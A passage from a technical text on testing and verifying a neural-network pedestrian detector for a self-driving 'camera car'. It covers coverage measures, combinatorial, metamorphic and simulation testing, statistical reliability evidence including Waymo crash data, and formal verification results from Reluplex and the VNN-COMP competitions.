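*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes that last result. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set can have lower coverage. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.42%.

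Kim and colleagues also question how the inventors ranked test sets to judge their measure. The inventors ranked a set of slightly altered images, all of which the network still classified as before, below the ordinary test set. When Kim and colleagues deliberately made 101 faulty versions of a network, the altered images exposed 46 of them and the ordinary set exposed 44. The difference is small, but it contradicts the ranking. They conclude that coverage is not the same as the ability to reveal faults, and that researchers should judge such measures on real or deliberately inserted faults. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

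Researchers still propose new coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists versions for transformers (the design behind most language models) and for networks that learn by trial and error. The analogy with code coverage remains doubtful. When a test runs a new line of code, it exercises a distinct piece of behaviour that somebody wrote. Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's behaviour may instead depend on the whole pattern of neuron activity, so a test that activates one more neuron need not exercise any new behaviour.

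Activity inside the network is useful for finding unusual images to label and examine more closely, but no coverage percentage, however high, can support a claim that testing has been sufficient.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The developers can instead take their targets from the ODD and the hazard analysis. *Combinatorial testing* starts with a list of parameters, each with a few values:

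| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Bright day, dull day, low sun, dusk, street lighting |
| Weather | Dry, drizzle, heavy rain, mist |
| Clothing | Dark coat, light coat, raincoat, high-visibility jacket, patterned dress, carnival costume |
| Pose | Walking, running, standing, crouching, sitting in a wheelchair |
| Part of the person hidden | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |

These make $5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 = 2{,}400$ combinations, which is a lot to stage on a test track. *Pairwise* testing requires only that each pair of values from different parameters appear in at least one test. There are 229 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. At least 30 tests are needed, because six kinds of clothing and five poses make 30 pairs and a test can contain only one of these. Thirty are also enough here, because a standard mathematical arrangement of 25 tests covers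 all pairs for parameters with up to five values, and five more tests can add the sixth kind of clothing. If some pairs can't occur in reality, the testers have to leave them out and rearrange the rest.

The reduction is large, but 2,370 of the full combinations remain untested. Most combinations of three values also remain untested, because each test covers only ten of the 1,086, so 30 tests can cover at most 300. For example, the tests might include a dark coat at dusk in full view, a dark coat half hidden on a bright day, and a light coat half hidden at dusk. A network could pass all three and still miss someone in a dark coat who is half hidden at dusk. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 150 tests.

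A more serious problem is that each pair may get only one test. In a conventional program, one test is often enough to reveal a fault, because a faulty line of code tends to fail every time the same two settings are combined. But a network that detects 95 of every 100 people in dark coats at dusk will most likely pass a single test of that pair, even though its 5% miss rate is 50 times the limit.

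Combinatorial testing therefore shows only that every pair of the listed conditions was tested. An assessor can check this against the list, whereas neuron coverage allows no comparable check. Combinatorial testing doesn't support claims about how often the network fails or about conditions that aren't on the list.

Some researchers try to avoid the list by having another network describe each image with a small set of numbers, then choosing tests that cover combinations of those numbers. Kim and colleagues report that one such method, input distribution coverage, correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the numbers often don't correspond to a named property, so they are hard to link to a requirement.

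### Who decides what the right answer was?

A test is useful only if someone knows what the output should have been. Software testers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*, and the lack of one the *oracle problem*. The requirements are the oracle for the braking rule, but a street photograph needs a person to act as the oracle by labelling it, which costs money and introduces mistakes. When a tool generates thousands of new images, none of them have been labelled.

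DeepXplore uses several networks as oracles for each other. If one outputs "turn left" and the others output "turn right", at least one of them is wrong, and no person has to look at the image to find this out. This requires networks that do the same job but don't make the same mistakes. If three networks were all trained on images taken on summer days, all three may miss the woman in low sun, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Pei and colleagues also label the new images for retraining by a majority vote of the networks, which would teach a network any error that most of them make.

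A generated image may not have a right answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the output of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, a similar tool. Many driving scenes had become completely white, so no person or program could work out from them how to steer, yet the tools still used the original steering angle as the correct answer.

### Changes with a known effect

*Metamorphic testing* lets testers check a model without knowing the right answer for an image. They change the image in a way that should either leave the output the same or alter it predictably, then compare the two outputs. The tools DeepTest and DeepRoad both work this way. DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow to driving scenes.

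The mirror-image rule from the partial specification is a valid relation for the camera car, and testers can extend it to the position of the box. Suppose an image is $W$ pixels wide and the network draws a box from column $l$ to column $r$. In the mirrored image, the box must run from $W - r$ to $W - l$, within a small tolerance. If the second box is missing, the network was wrong on at least one of the two images. Testers don't need labels to know this, so they can apply the relation to a million unlabelled images overnight. A failure on a mirrored image deserves investigation, but it might not matter on the road. Developers might object, for example, that a mirrored image from Germany shows cars driving on the left, which a car sold only in Germany will never encounter.

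A relation needs stated limits, because without them testers may record a failure where there is none. For example, the relation *adding a second pedestrian to the image must not remove the box around the first* doesn't hold if the second person stands in front of the first. The first is then no longer visible, and the network is right to drop the box. Testers can repair the relation by requiring that the two figures don't overlap. The blank driving scenes show the same kind of mistake, since "a change in brightness must not change the steering" is true only while the road remains visible.

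Passing such tests shows that the network is consistent under the changes the testers tried, but not that its outputs are correct. If it fails to detect the woman in low sun and also fails to detect her in the mirrored image, it still passes the test.

### Searching a simulated road

Simulation largely removes the oracle problem, because the simulated pedestrian's position is already known. Borg and colleagues recommended simulated test cases for whole systems in 2018. A simulator also lets testers test a complete encounter, including its timing, instead of a single image.

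*Scenario-based testing* organises these encounters. Testers take a description from the hazard analysis, such as "a person steps out from behind a parked van", and turn it into ranges, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 m/s and a sun 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon. Each test uses one value from each range. Five or six ranges give too many combinations to try them all, so *search-based testing* uses the results so far to choose the next ones.

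The search needs a score for how close each test came to failing. The network must report a person before the distance falls below 20.7 metres, so the score can be the distance at the first report minus 20.7 metres. In an invented example, the network first reports the pedestrian at 38 metres with the sun 40 degrees up, a margin of 17.3 metres. With the sun at 15 degrees, the margin is 8.3 metres. The program keeps the tests with the smallest margins, varies them slightly and runs them again. With the sun at 8 degrees and directly behind the person, the margin is 2.3 metres. At 6 degrees, the first report comes at 18 metres, which misses the requirement by 2.7 metres. Random testing might have needed thousands of runs to find this failure.

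Each failure is good evidence that the simulated car can fail, and it comes with exact settings, so engineers can replay it and look for the cause. But if 40 of 1,000 runs fail, the car's failure rate isn't 4%, since the search spends most of its runs where failures are likely. A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist, because it may have settled where every small change increases the margin while a worse region lies elsewhere. Ruling failures out would take a mathematical proof.

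### From the simulator to the road

Simulation results depend on how well the simulator imitates the road. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for instance, assumed perfect sensors, so they showed what the braking system could do with correct information, but not how well it would detect a woman with a bicycle at night.

A search makes this problem worse, because it selects for cases where the network does badly. If the simulator draws wet coats with an odd shine, the search may fill its list of failures with wet coats that no real camera would record. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If the simulated lens shows less glare than the real one, the search may never find the failures that low sun causes.

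*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a research workshop, describes how engineers tested a spacecraft system that uses a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper to catch debris. They had 20 requirements, including choosing where to grip and avoiding collisions, and ran experiments in simulation and on a physical test rig. For some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation, the physical tests revealed hardware limits.

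To measure the gap for the camera car, testers can run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Suppose that they run 200 and get these invented results:

| | Detected in time on the track | Missed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected in time in simulation** | 171 | 8 |
| **Missed in simulation** | 9 | 12 |

The network missed 21 pedestrians in simulation and 20 on the track, but only 12 misses occurred in both. The other nine simulated misses did not happen on the track. A developer who compared only the totals would trust the simulator too much. Testers have to compare individual scenarios under the conditions in which they want to rely on the simulator, because agreement on bright days does not show that it is accurate in glare.

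Simulator tests are therefore better evidence for claims about timing and the braking software than for claims about what the network detects. For detection, they are mainly useful for finding scenes worth repeating with a real camera.

### When tests leak into training

Tests lose their value if the network has learned from them, and systematic testing creates new ways for this to happen. When a search finds 40 failures in low sun, the developers will naturally add those scenes to the training data. If the retrained network then passes all 40, the result doesn't show whether it has learned to cope with glare in general or only in those scenes.

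Yan and colleagues found a clear case of such narrow learning. Networks retrained on images from coverage-guided tools resisted further images from those tools but not a standard gradient-based attack, and the reverse was true of networks retrained against that attack. Developers therefore need to check a repair with a different method from the one that found the fault.

A leak can also occur without any retraining on the test images. Suppose that the developers train 20 versions of the network, each of which misses two people in 1,000, twice the permitted rate. They test every version on the same 1,000 encounters and keep the best. One version has a probability of $0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135$ of missing nobody. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect result is

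$$1 - (1 - 0.135)^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

The developers would probably get a perfect score for a network that fails its requirement. Real versions tend to miss the same people, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Simulators add another way for training data to leak into the tests. If the training and test scenes use the same 50 digital pedestrians, a network can score well on new streets by learning only those 50 figures. Developers can reserve some figures, streets and real journeys for a final test that nobody looks at until the network is finished. If the network fails and they retrain it, they need a new test set.

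## Estimating failure rates from tests and operation

A reserved test of randomly chosen encounters can show how often the network fails, which a search for failures can't. Testers treat the network as a *black box*, feeding it encounters and checking the outputs while ignoring the weights. The method needs a way to recognise a miss and a great many encounters.

The network's failures are systematic, so the only randomness is in which encounters occur on the road. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the same point about conventional software, which receives random inputs from its environment. The miss probability per encounter is therefore the share of encounters on the road that the network would miss.

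### How many encounters without a miss?

Suppose that the network misses pedestrians with probability $p$, and that testers draw $n$ encounters independently from those on the road. The network gets through all of them without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this is at most 0.05, a network that bad would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. After a test without a miss, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below $p$. Solving for $n$ gives

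$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The developers derived a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters from the tolerable rate of missed braking. Testing against this limit at 95% confidence requires 2,995 encounters without a miss. A network that misses more often than the limit would pass this test less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the tested network meets the limit, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

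One miss makes the test longer. When misses are rare, the probability of seeing at most one in $n$ encounters is close to $(1+np)\,e^{-np}$, where $p$ is the miss rate. This falls to 0.05 when $np$ is 4.744, so the testers need about 4,744 encounters for a miss rate of 0.001.

They have to choose between these plans before they start. If they plan for 2,995 encounters, see one miss and then extend the test to 4,744, a network exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets two chances. The shorter plan also often rejects good networks. A network that misses one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss.

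If the developers relied only on ordinary driving, they would need about 30 million hours without a missed braking to support a rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour. That is over 3,400 years of continuous driving for one car. At one encounter per 10,000 hours, those hours would contain about 3,000 encounters, so they would provide the same evidence about the network as that number of staged encounters. Staging avoids the driving time between encounters, but the developers must then show that the staged encounters resemble real ones and estimate separately how often real ones occur.

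False alarms can happen at any moment, so staged tests don't help to estimate their rate. To show that the car makes at most one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the developers need about 30,000 hours of ordinary driving without one. A hundred cars driving five hours a day could do this in two months.

### Rates too low to test

Civil aviation's most critical systems are required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this requirement as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

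Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. A system that fails with a probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight runs for $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait over 1.1 million years on average for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Engineers have tried to shorten the wait with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the improvement each bug fix brings. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. Their fitted curve implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

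Littlewood and Strigini found that debugging brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. For one command and control system, testing for almost twelve times as long increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no prior opinion should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

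$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

so a thousand clean hours justify even odds on the next thousand. Even odds on a billion hours require a billion clean hours, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust the system. A good record for the development method adds little. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives it a probability of 11/12 of succeeding again.

The camera car is less affected by this problem because it seldom needs emergency braking, and a system that receives fewer inputs needs less testing time to meet the same target. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet the aviation target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to test per input, and that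 someone still has to judge every answer.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found their earlier conclusion still valid. They denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can feasibly gather. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are correct.

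They also reported that some people used their argument to defend approval based on the development process, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. This defence is poor because an assessor has reason to doubt that a system achieves a rate nobody can demonstrate, whatever process the developers followed. It is weaker still for a neural network, because many of the usual process checks do not apply.

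### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving car needs

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death to support the claim that it is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about twelve and a half years.

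Showing that the cars are better takes far longer, because testers must distinguish two similar rates. By the RAND calculation, showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, with around 43 deaths expected even at the improved rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

### Starting from partial knowledge

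The zero-failure formula leaves out everything engineers know before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) lets them use this knowledge without overstating it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities with the test results. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on details of the starting distribution that few assessors can justify.

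*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss probability is no higher than one in 10,000", and a lower bound on the miss probability. Of the many prior distributions that fit these constraints, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ the miss probability that the developers were aiming for, and $p$ the limit they need to show. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the worst case puts all the favourable belief at $\varepsilon$ and all the unfavourable belief just above $p$, where a bad network is hardest to catch. The confidence that the network meets its limit is then at least

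$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For the camera car, with $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $p = 10^{-3}$, confidence reaches 95% after 830 encounters, whereas the classical formula requires 2,995. If the developers start with only 50% confidence, they need about 3,270 encounters, more than under the classical formula.

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for Kalra and Paddock's problem, assuming that the engineers were aiming for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars had reached this goal, 69 million miles without a death would support the claim that they were at least as safe as humans. With 10% prior confidence, it would take 476 million miles.

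The saving depends on justifying the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The camera car has no such backup for its pedestrian detector, so its developers would have to justify the figure in some other way. The method also assumes a constant failure probability and independent trials, and it can't support a claim that the failure probability is below the goal $\varepsilon$, however long the test.

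A single miss can undo the benefit. If the floor for the camera car is one miss in a million, the 90% of favourable belief moves down to that floor in the worst case. A network that good would almost never miss anyone, so the observed miss is strong evidence against the favourable belief. The developers then need about 7,660 encounters, more than the classical 4,744.

### The record of a driverless fleet

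Kalra and Paddock were writing about tests before sale, but some driverless cars have since accumulated comparable distances in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, on similar types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes.

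| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Some of these counts are calculated from Waymo's rounded rates and percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution for rare events and assume the figures for human drivers are exact, so they reflect chance variation but not errors in the comparison.

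When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of Waymo crashes. Waymo shows that once the human benchmark exceeds about 100 million miles, adding more miles to it hardly narrows the uncertainty intervals. Critics therefore have a weak objection when they point out that Waymo's total is a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

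Another objection is that the taxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. This probably explains part of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries. It also doesn't affect the number of airbag deployments, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The choice of benchmark is more debatable because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The comparison therefore measures improvement over present traffic rather than over a sober driver in a new car. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it isn't fully independent. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

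Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Even without this correction, the rate for Waymo's cars would be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does the analysis itself, but other researchers can repeat it using public crash reports and the data Waymo publishes.

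The reductions in injuries and airbag crashes on city streets in these areas are too large to be due to chance. The result for serious injuries is also strong, though it is based on three crashes. Results for individual cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

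Waymo states that it has too few miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would barely support a claim that Waymo matches human drivers. The data also leave out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow.

Waymo's record shows an assessor of the camera car that a system containing opaque models can have a low crash rate. But the record covers Waymo's whole system, including its own sensors and the remote staff who help in unusual situations, and does not measure how often any one network misses a pedestrian.

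### Trials that aren't what they seem

All these calculations assume that the test encounters resemble those on the road. A network can pass 2,995 encounters drawn from summer traffic and still exceed its failure-rate limit in November, when more people cross at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Reweighting the results by condition corrects only for the conditions that the developers recorded. Monitors in the car must detect changed conditions in service.

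Treating correlated trials as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the testers collect encounters in groups of ten, with each group from one street on one evening, and the network either detects everyone in a group or misses everyone. The 2,995 encounters then amount to about 300 independent trials, which support a limit of one miss in 100 rather than one in 1,000. Results within real groups are less uniform, so correlation weakens the evidence less than this, but the testers have to estimate by how much.

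Data from real driving also include only the failures that someone notices. If the network misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the log may show an uneventful trip. If the developers learn of only half the misses, a record of 2,995 encounters without a known miss supports a limit of two misses in 1,000. False alarms are also hard to count, because when the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a collision.

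*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, though the result depends on how they model the other road users. The paper also examines logs that record failures without stating whether each was a miss or a false alarm. Assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to use them cautiously. The camera car's developers should therefore log the type of every failure as well as the total.

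### When an update resets the count

Strictly, operating hours count as evidence only for the version of the network that was running, so the count restarts whenever the network is retrained. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million camera-equipped cars and each drives for an hour a day. The fleet completes 30 million hours in a month, which quickly provides the evidence that the manufacturer could not gather before sale, though the public bears the risk in the meantime. If the manufacturer also updates the network every month, it has enough evidence about each version only when it replaces that version.

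Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave less data for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it can hide a bad release. Newer data can be informative if the fleet is large enough. Waymo's previous edition, which covered 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, also implied three serious crashes. The fleet then drove another 50.7 million miles without raising that count, while the number expected under the human benchmark rose by about eight. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

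Developers can reuse some evidence from an old version if they can justify a belief that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version must drive, depending on the strength of that belief. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, as in their earlier example. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The 80% figure is so high because the engineers' 90% confidence in the safety goal applied to the old version, and it extends to the new one only through their weaker belief that the new version is no worse.

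It is hard to justify 99% confidence in a retrained network because retraining can change so much. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release a new version in stages instead. A small fleet drives first, and the operator expands it only as failure-free trips support a prediction of safe operation over the next period. This limits how many people a bad update could harm, but each stage still needs enough driving to reveal that the update is bad.

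## Proving properties of a network mathematically

Even 2,995 encounters without a miss do not establish what the network will do in the next one. *Formal verification* can answer a narrower question with certainty. Engineers specify a set of inputs and a property that the output must have, and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. The set can be infinite because the verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on examples.

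Verification can work on an opaque network because it requires the values of the weights, which are all available, and not an understanding of what any weight is for. A successful proof therefore restores much of what deterministic analysis offers, which is a reproducible pass or fail for conditions that someone stated in advance.

### Local robustness

Researchers most often try to prove *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. By the definition that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give in *Reluplex*, a network is $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if

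$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta.$$

For an image, this means that every pixel can become brighter or darker by up to $\delta$, independently of the others. Researchers call the resulting set of images a ball around $x$, although its shape is a box. If $\delta$ is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a greyscale image of 1,000 pixels has up to $3^{1000}$ variants, or about $10^{477}$. A proof covers all of them, which testing could not do, and so rules out any adversarial example within $\delta$ of $x$.

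Like a metamorphic test, the definition of local robustness compares the network's outputs only with each other. If the network misses the woman in low sun, a proof of local robustness at that image would show only that it also misses her under every small change to the image.

### Bounding and splitting

A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output is enough to show how verifiers work:

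$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

If the inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $y$ is the contrast between them. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineers want to prove that $y$ is at most 0.3.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of $h_2$, so $y$ is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be 0.2 at once. That would require $x_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$.

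Splitting the problem in two avoids this error:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 0.2.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is again at most 0.2.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so $y$ never exceeds 0.2 and the property holds. If the engineers had required $y$ to be at most 0.15, the same split would have led to a counterexample, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$.

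A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every property that is true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, because a bound that is too loose can leave a true property unproven. A method that keeps splitting until it has settled every case is complete.

Many current verifiers use a sharper kind of bound. Write $z$ for $x_1 - x_2$. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the value of $h_1$ never rises above the straight line $0.5z + 0.1$, and $h_2$ never rises above $-0.5z + 0.1$. Adding the two lines gives

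$$y \le (0.5z + 0.1) + (-0.5z + 0.1) = 0.2.$$

The $z$ cancels because the lines keep the connection between the two nodes, which interval bounds discard. In this example, that proves the property without splitting. In a deep network, however, the small gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the final bound may again be too loose.

*Branch-and-bound* combines bounding with splitting. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set. If those bounds don't prove the property, it picks a node whose sum could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds the output in each. The new bounds are tighter because the node's output is a linear function of its sum in each case. The verifier drops the cases it has proved and splits the others until no cases remain, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

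Each split can double the number of cases, so $n$ undecided nodes can produce $2^n$ of them. Ten nodes make at most 1,024 cases, but 300 make about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Better programming probably can't remove this worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, by showing that a network can encode logic puzzles. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, the expression

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

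equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, so a single node can compute "or". A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that any method could be. Real networks are often easier than the worst case because the bounds settle most nodes without a split.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. According to Katz and colleagues, 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace more than 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden nodes in six layers. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule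 out a bad advisory in situations that weren't simulated.

Verifiers before 2017 could handle only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, handled much larger networks by postponing splits, which check a node's two linear cases separately. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first allows nodes to violate the $\max(0, \cdot)$ rule. It then repairs these nodes one by one, and splits a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

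They checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required advisory | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low is good) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead, first version | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
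| Other aircraft directly ahead, second version | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. They may well have been right, but an assessor should ask for reasons when someone drops a requirement after its proof fails.

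Verification has since become faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three tools settled all 186, including the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to settle. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, since all three ran on GPUs.

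### What verifiers can handle now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect result loses 150. The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 edition has 13 tools and 24 main sets.

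The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and branch-and-bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |
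| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| A reduced YOLO object detector | – | Still finds the same object | 72 | 66 | 0 |

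VGG-16 was the largest network, but its size is a poor measure of how hard the proofs were. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and a change to one pixel may leave few nodes undecided. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but they contain more complicated operations than $\max(0, \cdot)$, and the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which round many of their internal values to +1 or −1.

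The object detector most closely resembles the camera car's network. For each image, at least one box must still mark the same object with a score above a threshold, however the pixels change within the limit. An assessor of the camera car would want a statement much like this one. But to make the proofs feasible, the designers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network, and its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels.

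Many problems need no splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property using bounds alone. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46%, including 149 of the 150 on malware classifiers. It proved no properties of the classifiers for 100 kinds of object, but the designers of that set had already removed the problems that simple bounds could solve.

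Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks, which sort small photos into ten classes. One, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove local robustness for 66%. For another network, with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy to make proofs possible would be more dangerous than a more accurate one without proofs.

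### A pedestrian has no formula

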